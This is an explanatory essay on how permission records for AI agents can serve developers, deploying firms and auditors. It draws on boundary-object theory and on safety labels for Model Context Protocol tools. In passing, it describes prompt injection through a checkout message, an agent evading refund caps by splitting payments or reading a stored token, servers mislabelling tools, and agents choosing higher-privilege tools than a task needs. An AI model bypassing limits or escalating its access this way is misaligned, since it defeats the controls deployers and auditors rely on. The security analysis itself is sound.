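# Can one permission record for an AI agent serve its developer, the firm that deploys it and an outside auditor?

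## Who sets an agent's permissions, and what each party knows

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools on someone's behalf. Firms use agents to answer customers, write software and handle purchasing, and someone has to decide which databases and accounts each agent may use and how much money it may spend. A permission record is any shared artefact that states what an agent may do, such as a label on a tool, an access token, a prompt, a policy file or a security plan. The people who write these records and the people who rely on them often work for different firms, and each group knows things about the agent that the other does not.

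### Agents and tools

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a defined set of arguments and does one kind of thing, such as writing a file or searching the web. At the start of a task, the software around the model (the runtime) sends it the standing instructions, the user's message, any stored memories and a description of each available tool, all as text. The model replies with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

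To use a database, the model writes a request, and other software that holds a password or token acts on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single action may involve four different entities: the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the step, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the call.

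In an invented example, a shop uses a customer-service agent to handle its support inbox. The agent has three tools. The first reads an order, including the buyer's name, address and any message left at checkout. The second issues a refund through the shop's payment company. The third sends an email from the support account to any address. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the order, refunds $40 and emails a confirmation.

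### Four meanings of "permission"

This agent's refund limit is different in each of four places. The shop's staff handbook sets it at $100, and anything larger goes to a supervisor. The agent's system prompt, the text that the model receives before each conversation, sets it at $150 because a manager raised it for the holidays and never changed it back. The refund tool's code rejects any single call above $500. The token that the tool presents to the payment company allows a full refund of any charge on the shop's account.

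All four are called "permissions" in ordinary speech, but they have very different effects. The handbook entry is a description that no software reads. The prompt is an instruction that usually influences what the model does, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) denies that role prompts can set an enforceable boundary by themselves. Pirch and colleagues explain that such guidance works only through the model, so later text can override it. For example, a buyer could type "supervisor has approved $400" into the checkout message, and the model might accept it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The $500 check is a rule that software enforces regardless of what the model has read.

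Effective authority is what the agent's credentials and connections let it do in practice, whatever any document says. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines it as every operation, paired with the resource it acts on, that the agent can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. By that definition, the shop agent's effective authority matches none of the three written limits. Nothing counts the calls, so the agent can refund a $900 order in two payments of $450. If the token is stored in a file that the agent can read, the agent can bypass even the $500 check.

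Such gaps can open without carelessness, although the forgotten holiday limit was careless. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes a system in which the rule "Send summary *S* to Alice" becomes a credential that allows its holder to send mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but none enforces the original restriction to that summary and that recipient. The shop's rule, which allows refunds up to $100 for damaged goods, loses its damage condition in the same way if the payment company's token has no field for "damaged".

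A tool's description can also misstate what its code does. Many agents find their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) covers 2,214 of these servers, of which 775 (35%) had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. For example, a refund tool's description might not mention that the tool also closes the customer's account.

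A correct list of an agent's tools may also fail to show what the agent can do by combining them. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) uses the computer scientist Mark Miller's distinction between permission, the right to use an object directly, and authority, which also includes what one can bring about indirectly. The shop's agent has no tool called "publish customer addresses", but it can read an order and email anyone, so it can still disclose an address. Parkinson and colleagues describe private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside as a dangerous combination that can't be seen in any single call. The refund agent has all three as soon as it opens an order that contains a message.

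### Developer, deployer and auditor

The deployer is the firm that puts the agent to work on its own systems and data, here the shop. The auditor is an outside party that checks what the agent may do and what it did. "Developer" is ambiguous because it can mean whoever builds the model, the agent or one of its tools. The shop's agent could have five developers: the agent builder that sells it, the model maker that rents the builder a language model, and the separate makers of the order system, the payment service and the email service.

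Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes much the same chain. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates model developers, system providers, tooling providers and the deploying organisation, which may also build agents in-house. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a later update also distinguishes platform providers from system providers and app developers.

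Dividing the work this way also divides knowledge of the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) starts from an arrangement it assumes is common, in which the model's vendor hosts and logs the model, while the runtime and tools run on the operator's own infrastructure, where the vendor cannot see them. The operator may never have seen the code of a tool it bought. This is knowledge asymmetry, in which each party knows facts about the agent, its tools or its data that the others lack. For the refund agent, the knowledge might be divided as follows.

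| | Model maker and agent builder | Tool makers | Deployer (the shop) | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools' code | The builder knows the descriptions and has tried the tools; the model maker knows less | Each knows its own tool only | Descriptions, plus any odd behaviour that staff have noticed | Whatever a contract opens up |
| Credentials | The builder knows what access the agent asks for at installation | Each knows exactly what its own tokens allow | Which tokens exist and who approved them, but often not everything they allow | Lists exported from the shop's systems |
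| Customer data | The model maker receives whatever enters a prompt | Each holds one slice: orders, payments or emails | What the data mean and which customers need special care | Samples, perhaps with names removed |
| Business limits | Whatever the shop typed into the settings | The generic caps that the tool offers | The limits, the reasons for them and the unwritten exceptions | The written policy, in the version the shop hands over |
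| Logs | The model maker has prompts and replies | Calls that reached their own service | The agent's log and those of the shop's own systems | Copies that the shop supplies |

The shop's column is the fullest, but it is weakest on the two facts that determine effective authority: the tools' code and the exact reach of the tokens. A shop that wrote its own tools would know more about their code.

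The parties also want different things from a record. Their questions run roughly like this:

- The model maker: what will people connect the model to, and how much harm could a wrong action do there?
- The agent builder: which tools will the agent find at this shop, and which calls must wait for a person?
- Each tool maker: on whose behalf does this call arrive, and did that person allow this operation with this amount or recipient?
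- The shop: what is the most that the agent could lose or leak today, which limits does software enforce, and how does one cut off access?
- The auditor: which version of which policy applied to which actions, which records would settle whether the agent complied, and who wrote them?

The auditor's list follows Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which uses a hypothetical case to show why it matters who writes a record. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's configuration allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. This shows what the agent could do, but not what it did. For one email sent in March, the agent's own log records a confirmation from the chat window, but the firm's policy requires an approved grant from its authorization server. The server's log has no grant for that email. If the log is complete, the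 firm's claim is false, though an employee who remembers clicking "confirm" might sincerely dispute that.

An auditor can work around some of this by comparing sources. The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) begins with an inventory of the agent's tools, its credential scopes and the systems it acts on. A third party checks this inventory against the identity provider, the secrets store and the gateway configuration. The logs also depend on more than one firm. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agent developers build logging that captures tool calls and their parameters, and deployers configure it and protect it from tampering. If the developer's logging doesn't capture refund amounts, the shop that deploys the agent may have nothing useful to give the auditor.

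### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Security engineers' standard rule for granting access is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its job requires. For the refund agent, this might mean a token that covers only refunds, an order tool that returns only the order under discussion, and an email tool that writes only to the address on that order.

Practice falls well short of this, and did so before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used 1% of their permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by six national cyber agencies, warns that organisations often grant agents too much access at the design stage, such as a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings. In one of its scenarios, which resembles the shop's, a firm adds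 a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Carelessness explains part of this, but a more basic problem is that least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its job needs, assumes the job is known in advance. Wei and Xiong point out that an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. An agent drafting a report could work from approved records locally or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions limited to exactly what the outside service requires would satisfy least privilege but still be excessive, because the local plan doesn't require disclosing the records. The US standards agency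 NIST treats the question as open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task but not for the next, repairing a broken build, which requires writing code. A fixed rule can also fail in customer service, where requests look more uniform. If emails may go only to the address on the order, someone who asks for help with a lamp they received as a gift will not get the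 reply, because it goes to the buyer.

One remedy is to work out permissions afresh for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 office tasks at a fictional company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. Compared with granting every permission, fixed limits for each department reduced risk-weighted access by 27.9%. Adding a small model that read the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%, though this figure includes permissions that the system wrongly removed. At its standard setting, the small model denied a necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, denied too much in 11% and granted too much in 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must deny necessary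 permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met that standard at any setting.

Independent experts who relabelled tasks agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so people can apparently identify the permissions a clearly written task needs. But the experts chose from a list with entries like "send external email", which doesn't specify the recipient. For the refund agent, most of the difficulty is in deciding which recipients and amounts to allow.

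*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents built on many mainstream models choose more powerful tools even when a low-privilege one is sufficient, or switch to them after a temporary failure, though further training significantly reduced this behaviour. Whoever writes the permission record therefore has to account for both the plan the agent should choose and the others it might choose, or rely on approval prompts and leave the judgement to the person using the agent.

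### When a record is legible

A record is legible to a reader if they can use it to correctly answer the questions their work raises. Clear prose is not enough. The shop's manager can easily read the system prompt but will wrongly conclude that refunds stop at $150, so the prompt is illegible to the manager on the question of possible losses. The payment company's engineers can read the token's scope and know exactly what it allows, but an auditor may learn nothing from the same text. The handbook is a good source for the auditor on what the policy was, but a poor one on what the agent could have done.

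The developer, the deployer and the auditor of an AI agent know different things and need different answers from its permission record. Each could have a separate record, but the $100, $150 and $500 figures would then appear in more places and could become inconsistent. They could instead share one record that each uses in its own way, which sociologists call a boundary object. Can one record be flexible enough to serve all three and still state reliably what the agent may do?

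## The Berkeley zoology museum and the theory of boundary objects

The idea of a boundary object comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Star and Griesemer used letters, field notebooks and course handouts to study how people with very different aims had built a collection that scientists could rely on. They started from the finding that people can work together without agreeing. Earlier sociologists of science had tended to describe such cooperation from the scientist's side, with the scientist recruiting outsiders by recasting their concerns as scientific ones. Star and Griesemer thought that several parties at the museum were recruiting one another at the same time, so no single viewpoint, including the director's, could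 explain how they managed to work together.

### What each party wanted from the museum

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, staff and expeditions. She was also a keen amateur collector and contributed over 20,000 specimens herself. She saw California's wildlife disappearing as settlement spread and wanted to preserve a record of it. She cared much more about whether the staff looked after the collection properly than about the theories scientists might build on it.

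Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted to extend Darwin's theory by explaining how a changing environment drives natural selection, a subject on which Darwin had said little. He needed to know which species and subspecies lived together in a place, at what time of day and in which season, and he needed someone to collect there again years later. He also hoped to make Berkeley the scientific authority on the west coast, so he wanted the museum's own staff to write up a set of Alaskan mammals, although the federal Biological Survey could have done it faster.

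Amateur naturalists did much of the collecting. They enjoyed the expeditions and wanted to contribute to scholarly work, which they hoped would strengthen their conservation campaigns. They dealt with trappers, most of whom wanted money. Alexander complained in a 1911 letter about a trapper named Knowles, who had sent in two broken skulls. She wrote that it seemed next to impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head. She kept Knowles on because she hoped he would catch a panther.

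The university administration wanted to compete with the eastern universities and valued the museum for the funding and prestige it brought. This annoyed Alexander. Grinnell replied that money was the common standard and that the museum's intrinsic value stayed the same however the university measured it.

A bobcat skin could satisfy all of these people. The trapper could sell it, and the collector who bought it could contribute it to science. Alexander could preserve one more piece of California's vanishing wildlife, and the university got a slightly better collection. Grinnell got a data point if someone had recorded where and when the animal was caught. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is just dead meat.

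The field notes made the skin useful to Grinnell. His staff used specimens and notes to list the species found at each place. They plotted the species' ranges on maps and marked off areas where groups of species occurred together. They drew physical conditions such as temperature and rainfall on separate maps, then overlaid the two kinds of map. The closest matches suggested which conditions kept a species from spreading further. Collectors didn't need to understand this analysis to write good notes.

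Maps of California worked in a similar way. The collectors' and conservationists' maps showed campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were filled with shaded areas called life zones. The state border gave Grinnell a manageable region to study, gave the amateurs a home territory to protect and helped the university show that it served the people of California. A later member of staff summed up the policy of staying within the state as turning back at Nevada.

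### What makes something a boundary object

Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as objects that are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of the parties who use them, yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Such objects belong to several social worlds at once and meet the information needs of each. They can be physical, like an animal skin, or abstract, like a species.

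The definition adds that boundary objects are "weakly structured in common use" and become "strongly structured in individual-site use". The collectors and the biologists shared little more than an outline of California. A biologist at the museum filled it with life zones, each with its own defining species, and a collector planning a trip filled it with roads. Both versions were far more detailed than the shared outline, but anyone could still see that they were maps of California.

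For the refund agent from the previous section, the phrase "may issue refunds" is something like this outline. Everyone involved would accept it, and the shop fills it in with the rules in its handbook, while the payment company fills it in with the scope of a token. But the analogy fails at the border. California's border stayed the same whatever people drew inside it, while the parties have put the refund agent's border in different places, at $100, $150, $500 or the whole charge.

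### Four types, at the museum and at the shop

Star and Griesemer sort the museum's boundary objects into four types. They warn that the list is incomplete and that real objects mix the types, so the counterparts below are ways of looking at a permission record and needn't be separate documents.

A repository is an ordered collection with a standard index, such as a library or the museum itself. People with different purposes can each take what they need without first negotiating over those purposes. For the refund agent, the repository could hold every tool description, token scope, prompt version and log, indexed by tool and date. An auditor could pull out everything that applied in March, and the payment company only the calls to its own service. The index matters a great deal, since Grinnell held that any record left out of order is lost. A repository can also hold contradictions indefinitely.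 The shop's three conflicting written refund limits could all stay in it, each correctly filed.

Ideal types are descriptions that fit no single case exactly. Star and Griesemer's example is the species, which collectors and theorists could both talk about even though no specimen is the species itself. The vagueness is useful because each party can adapt the description to its own site. A diagram with the agent drawn between an inbox and a payment company would serve the same purpose in a meeting between the shop and the agent's builder. But it would be a poor source for anyone who wants to know what the agent can do, because an ideal type works by leaving out local details, and effective authority often depends on a local detail, such as a token stored in a file that the agent can read.

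With coincident boundaries, the parties share an outline but fill it with different contents, as they did with California. For the shop, the outline might be a list of the systems the agent can reach. The payment company would think of charges and tokens, the shop's staff of customers and complaints, and the auditor of places to take samples. They could all work separately as long as the list was correct. If the support account also opens a shared drive that nobody listed, the list is wrong for everyone.

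Finally, the museum gave its collectors standardized forms to fill in when they obtained an animal. Forms let scattered people send back the same kinds of information, which is then passed on unchanged. A form for the refund agent might have boxes for each tool's operation, the accounts it can act on, its maximum per call and its maximum per day. An accurate "none" for the daily maximum would show that the agent can refund a $900 order in two halves. But forms also remove local uncertainty, which isn't always an advantage, though Star and Griesemer count it as one. Once somebody has typed "$100" into a box marked "limit", a reader can no longer tell that the number came from a handbook that no software reads.

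### How the museum standardized its methods

Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success to two major factors, boundary objects and methods standardization. Methods standardization means agreeing on how to record something without agreeing on why it matters.

A handout from Grinnell's natural history course shows how detailed the rules were. Collectors had to number everything from an expedition in one series, including nests, eggs and road-kills. They had to record each location precisely, with altitude and county, and keep to a fixed order on tags and in notebooks. The contents of an animal's cheek pouches went into small labelled envelopes or boxes. Students even had to pay close attention to punctuation. The most important rule was to write full notes, even if much of what they recorded seemed worthless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need.

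These rules were strict, but an amateur could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory. A collector who doubted Darwin could still fill in the same notebook as a professor who didn't. Such disagreements seldom had to come up, because the method covered how to do the work and not why.

Grinnell also had to judge how much he could ask of collectors. They were already camping in the wilderness, outwitting animals and bargaining with farmers, and instructions that made this much harder would have driven them away. Star and Griesemer compare his method to a mesh that specimens had to pass through before their collectors received money or scientific recognition. It was fine enough to keep out useless material and wide enough for most collectors to get their specimens through. The museum could withhold payment, and the common method rested partly on Alexander's fortune and Grinnell's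 growing authority. Star and Griesemer say that protocols are sure to fail if they simply impose one group's vision on the rest, but they describe no protocol that failed for this reason.

The shop, its suppliers and its auditor could adopt a similar method by agreeing to record every limit with its period, its conditions, the software that enforces it and the date someone last tested it. They could do this without the payment company knowing why the shop chose $100 or the shop understanding how tokens work. The record would still include the main fact about the handbook's limit, that nothing enforces it, because they would have to fill in the "enforced by" entry.

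A good form doesn't guarantee good entries. Grinnell thought that writing labels took "exceptional genius plus training". He traced many errors in the published literature to mistakes on labels, and by then the errors were almost impossible to correct.

Methods alone were not enough for the museum either, according to Star and Griesemer. Its other means of cooperation were "not engineered as such by any one individual or group" but emerged as people worked together. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to design a shared permission record from scratch. Grinnell did design the collecting rules, though, so perhaps a designer can set the method but has to wait to see which documents people come to share.

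The study covers only one museum, and Star and Griesemer call their discussion suggestive rather than conclusive. They also admit a bias towards managers, since the university kept the director's and the patron's papers in its central archives while the collectors' and trappers' records were scattered. They write little about amateurs who found the forms tiresome and gave up. And because this successful museum had both standardized methods and boundary objects, we can't tell from it how well either would have worked without the other.

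### Shared work, and conflicts of interest

Many researchers took up the concept, but Star came to think that they had kept only part of it. *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010) restates the concept as three components. The first is interpretive flexibility, which means that one object can mean different things to different groups. The second is the structure of the information and work needs that the object serves. The third is the movement back and forth between the loose, shared version of the object and the more detailed versions that each group makes for itself. Star complains that users of the concept concentrated on interpretive flexibility and often confused it with this movement.

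Almost anything can mean different things to different people, so flexibility alone isn't enough to make something a boundary object. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a university guide to the concept, explains that Star also required the groups to have a specific need to work together, even though their interests differ. Suppose the shop's website says "our assistant acts responsibly". Customers, managers and auditors could each interpret this differently, but nobody uses the sentence to approve or block a refund, so it isn't a boundary object in Star's sense.

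The back-and-forth movement occurs, for example, when a manager reads "refunds up to $100" in the shared record, opens the refund tool's settings, finds $500 there and goes back to correct one or the other. If managers only ever change the settings, the shared record gradually becomes wrong, even though everyone can still interpret it.

Star adds that boundary objects are not useful at every scale. For the shop, the word "permission" is probably too broad to coordinate anything, and a single field inside a token is probably too narrow, because only the payment company's engineers look at it. The guide also cites the argument in Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that people who live with a classification long enough come to see it as natural and forget its history. "Read-only" could easily become such a category, and a new employee might never ask who decided which tools belong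 in it.

Paul Carlile, a management researcher, applied the theory to product development, where departments often have something to lose by cooperating. For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), he observed four departments that depended on one another to create and produce a high-volume product. He describes their knowledge as "invested" in their own practice, and he found that the consequences of working across departments often made this knowledge a barrier. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) develops this into a framework of three kinds of boundary. Carlile explains the framework in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004), using everyday terms such as "price" and "specification".

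At a syntactic boundary, conditions are stable and the parties already have a common language, so they only need to transfer information. Everyone knows what "price" covers, and someone just has to state the figure. A semantic boundary appears when something new makes the old words ambiguous. The parties then have to work out what "price" now means, which Carlile calls translation. At a pragmatic boundary, they also have conflicting interests. Someone will have to give up a familiar way of working or accept a loss, so the parties must negotiate and change what they know, which he calls transformation. These requirements build on one another, so people who negotiate over a price still need a shared word for it.

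The refund limit can involve all three kinds. If the shop and the agent's builder both understand "$500 per call", one can tell the other the limit. If the shop takes "$500" to mean per customer and the builder takes it to mean per call, they need to translate, and sending the number again won't help. If the shop wants the payment company to offer tokens that work only for damaged goods, the payment company would have to pay for new software that mostly benefits the shop, and no wording of the permission record can settle this conflict.

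Carlile's main example comes from jet engines. Pratt & Whitney dominated the market for passenger jet engines through the 1980s. In the 1990s General Electric began to sell its engines at cost and earn its money from servicing them, so it had to redesign them to be easy to service. Maintenance workers gained a say in design, and engineers had to accept suggestions from people they hadn't had to consult before. Pratt & Whitney saw the change coming and bought service companies, but it left its products and organisation much as they were. It then made money servicing General Electric's engines and mostly lost money servicing its own. In Carlile's terms, Pratt & Whitney went on transferring familiar knowledge at a boundary that required transformation. He uses the case to illustrate his framework rather than test it, and engines sold at cost might have won customers even without the reorganisation.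 Still, firms that share permission records could plausibly make the same mistake and keep clarifying a document when they actually disagree about who should pay.

### Documents that people share and documents that they use

In *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice* (2005), Levina and Vaast distinguish designated boundary objects from boundary objects-in-use. A designated boundary object is one that someone in authority, such as a manager, has named as useful to several groups, though this doesn't make anyone use it. A boundary object-in-use is one that the groups have worked into what they do and recognise as something they have in common. The distinction came out of two long field studies.

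One took place at a French insurer they call Insura, where about 400 people at headquarters supported sales agents across the country. Headquarters designed posters for the agents, who found them too abstract and made their own. An intranet followed in December 1999. Dominique, the employee who built it, had been a sales agent for years, but he didn't consult his former colleagues because he assumed they would have no opinion. For six months the agents used it almost only to report their sales.

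Dominique then visited about 40 local teams. The agents told him that the intranet didn't answer their daily questions, so he added a page where they could put questions to headquarters. Six people there had to reply within 24 hours, in no more than two paragraphs. Both agents and headquarters used the page substantially. The posters and the first version of the intranet remained designated boundary objects, while the question page became a boundary object in use. Dominique's visits may have mattered as much as the page did, and Levina and Vaast attribute much of the change to his standing among the agents.

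Their other study followed a web consultancy and its client, a publisher. Early on, the client's coordinator gave the consultants its strategic plan and market analysis, which the consultancy's managers dismissed as useless pieces of paper. Later, junior consultants and the publisher's staff together wrote a set of "use cases", which specified what the new website had to do. These worked well for both firms. The consultancy then passed them to its graphic designers, who had joined late and had little contact with the client. The designers couldn't make sense of the use cases and sometimes threw them in the bin, and design work stalled for several weeks.

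So the same document worked as a boundary object between two firms but was useless between two teams within one of them. The auditor of an AI agent is often in the designers' position. A shop and an agent builder might draw up a permission record over months of meetings and find it clear, partly because they remember what they meant, but the auditor arrives afterwards and has only the text.

For *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* (2019), Wohlrab, Pelliccione and colleagues worked with 53 practitioners at six companies, most of them carmakers moving to agile methods, in which small teams work in short cycles and write fewer documents. The practitioners wanted to know which documents they could drop. Wohlrab and colleagues advise them to separate what several groups need, such as models of the whole vehicle's architecture and its high-level requirements, from what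 only one team needs, such as detailed test cases.

The shared documents were easily neglected. One chief architect had expected the teams to try to influence the whole product, but they concentrated on their own deliverables. Nobody was clearly responsible for the architecture models, which gradually stopped matching the product. People took better care of what the researchers call prescriptive models, from which software generates code. One architect explained that the product doesn't work if such a model is out of date. An outdated description doesn't cause a failure that would alert people to the problem.

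This probably carries over to permission records. The shop would soon notice if the refund tool's $500 check were wrong in a way that blocked ordinary refunds, whereas an outdated handbook could go unnoticed for years. That isn't enough reason to keep only the rules that software enforces. As one of the practitioners pointed out, a prescriptive model captures how something is done and not why, so an auditor who finds a $500 check in the code still can't tell whether someone chose $500 or left a default in place. A check that is too generous may also never draw a complaint, because it blocks nobody.

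Wohlrab and colleagues recommend that representatives of the affected teams look after each shared document and that everyone regularly review which documents still matter. They also looked for boundary objects in one carmaker's engineering database, where 11 safety-critical functions involved 9,864 items, by checking which items people in different areas of work referred to. This is a practical way to find out what people share, rather than what a manager has designated. The evidence for the recommendations is weaker. Most of the 31 people who answered a questionnaire rated them at least moderately valuable, but the study didn't measure whether following them kept documents more accurate.

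### Four tests for a shared permission record

This literature suggests four questions to ask of any document that several parties rely on to know what an agent may do:

- Do all the parties point to the same thing?
- Does each party get what its own work needs?
- Do they share a method for filling it in and checking it?
- Does the work survive when their readings differ?

Star and Griesemer's definition includes a common identity, which is harder to secure for a text file than for a numbered animal skin. If the shop shows its auditor the current system prompt while the agent is still running last month's, the shop and the auditor are using one name for two different objects. The parties need a way to establish which version they mean and which agent it governs.

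Legibility, as the previous section used the term, is close to whether each party gets what its work needs. Simplifying a record for everybody doesn't necessarily achieve that. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 people at 14 organisations about how designers and engineers build AI products together. In ordinary software projects, each side gives the other a clean specification and keeps its internal details to itself. This worked badly with AI, because designers couldn't plan for a model's mistakes without knowing something about the model and its data. Successful teams improvised documents that exposed some of the hidden details. A permission record might likewise have to show the shop some of the detail behind "can issue refunds", for example that the tool never adds up refunds across separate calls. The interviews covered people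 who could discuss such documents with each other, which an outside auditor often can't do.

The question about method comes from Grinnell's rules for collectors, with more emphasis on checking. A museum could check a label against the skin it came with. The equivalent check for an agent's permission record is to attempt a $501 refund on a test account and see whether it goes through. An auditor who can only compare documents may miss an error that appears in all of them.

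The remaining question is whether the work can continue when the parties interpret the same object differently. That is harder with permissions than with specimens. The museum's parties could mostly work in parallel and, as Star and Griesemer describe it, pooled only what was essential to keep the information coherent. Alexander could think of a bobcat as a relic of old California and Grinnell could think of it as evidence about rainfall without either view changing the specimen. If Grinnell's interpretation was mistaken, a later scientist could re-examine the bobcat.

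A permission record has no such separation, because one party's reading soon becomes an action that affects another party's money or data. The shop and the payment company can read the refund limit differently without conflict only until the agent attempts a refund that one reading allows and the other doesn't. Then the service carries out what the token allows. Once the customer has the money, nobody can reinterpret the payment the way a zoologist reinterprets a skin. Unlike the animals in Grinnell's museum, some people can also profit from ambiguity in the record. A buyer who attempts prompt injection is deliberately looking for a gap between what the shop meant and what the software accepts.

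Star and Griesemer do mention a case in which two uses of an object were incompatible. An expedition to Mongolia found that local people guarded the fossil beds well, used the fossils in geomancy, and also dissolved them in liquid and drank them. The visiting palaeontologists wanted to study the same fossils, which was impossible once they had been dissolved.

Even at Berkeley, interpretation had limits, because Grinnell insisted that every item on a label be "precise as to fact". People could disagree about what an animal meant because they agreed on where and when somebody had caught it. The shop and its suppliers may be able to divide a permission record in the same way. They can disagree about why the limit is $100 and whether that is generous, but they need to agree on whether the agent's next call for $101 will go through.

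## Safety labels on tools in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker attach four yes-or-no labels to the tool, for example to mark it as read-only or destructive. These labels are among the shortest permission records in wide use. The maker, the agent's builder, the deployer and an auditor all see the same four labels, so they are a good test of whether people who read the same text also agree on what the agent's next call will do.

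The labels are part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### Servers, hosts and the person in between

MCP involves two kinds of program. A server offers tools, and a host, such as a coding assistant or a chat application, runs the model and forwards its calls to the server. Developers often use "client" to mean the host, or the part of it that talks to servers. In the shop example, the payment company would run a server that offers the refund tool, and the agent builder would supply the host.

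The host first requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description, arguments and any labels. The model chooses a tool from this list, and each call passes through both the host and the server.

The host can ask a person to approve a tool call before forwarding it, and the server can ask before running the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current specification, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny calls. In documents of this kind, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so the specification doesn't rule out a host that never asks for approval.

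It is harder for a server to ask the user a question than for the host, because the user interacts with the host. MCP therefore provides elicitation, which lets a server send the user a question through the host. Suppose the payment company wants a person to approve every refund above $100. When the model requests a $400 refund, the server holds it and returns a question with a short form. The host shows both to the user, who can accept, decline or close the window. The host then sends the call again with the answer attached.

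A server can use elicitation only if the host has declared support for it. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires servers to handle cases where the user declines or the host fails to process the question, but it doesn't specify whether a tool should run when the server can't ask at all. The payment company could therefore refuse every large refund requested through a host that doesn't support elicitation, or pay them all, without violating the specification.

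### The four labels and their defaults

In MCP, the labels are called annotations. The definitions below follow *Class ToolAnnotations*, Model Context Protocol's documentation for one of its official software kits.

| Label | Meaning of "true" | Assumed if missing | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't create, change or delete data in any system | False | True for the tool that looks up orders |
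| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, and not only additions | True | Arguable for refunds |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | False for emails, since a second call sends a second email |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an unpredictable range of outside parties or sources | True | True for the email tool, which can write to any address |

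When a label is missing, a host should assume the riskier value. It should treat a tool with no labels as one that makes changes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

Honest makers could still disagree about how to label the refund tool. A refund adds an entry to the payment company's ledger and deletes nothing, so the company could reasonably mark the tool as non-destructive. The shop would probably call the tool destructive because it can't easily get its money back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) supports the shop's reading, since it defines a destructive tool as one that performs irreversible actions. The open-world label is also ambiguous. MCP's maintainers note on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that "external" can mean outside a company's network or outside the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs.

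The maintainers also recount an early dispute about whether the labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a host could do with a label it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer, who took part in the same review, argued that hosts should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. They settled on calling every label a hint. Under the specification, hosts must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each host decides which servers to trust. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. According to the maintainers, most hosts in practice trust a server because somebody installed it.

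### What tool makers put in the labels

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the labels on tools from servers in MCP's official registry, a public directory where anyone can list a server. On 27 July 2026, the registry listed 18,688 servers, of which 9,234 had an address the researchers could contact over the internet. They asked each of these servers for its list of tools but did not call any of the tools. Just over half (4,838) replied, listing 98,291 tools in total.

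The destructive label, which marks a tool as destructive or not, appeared on 65.8% of the tools. For most of those tools it added no information, because they were also labeled read-only, and a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. Only 12.9% of all tools had an informative destructive label, and only 3.1% had one that marked the tool as destructive.

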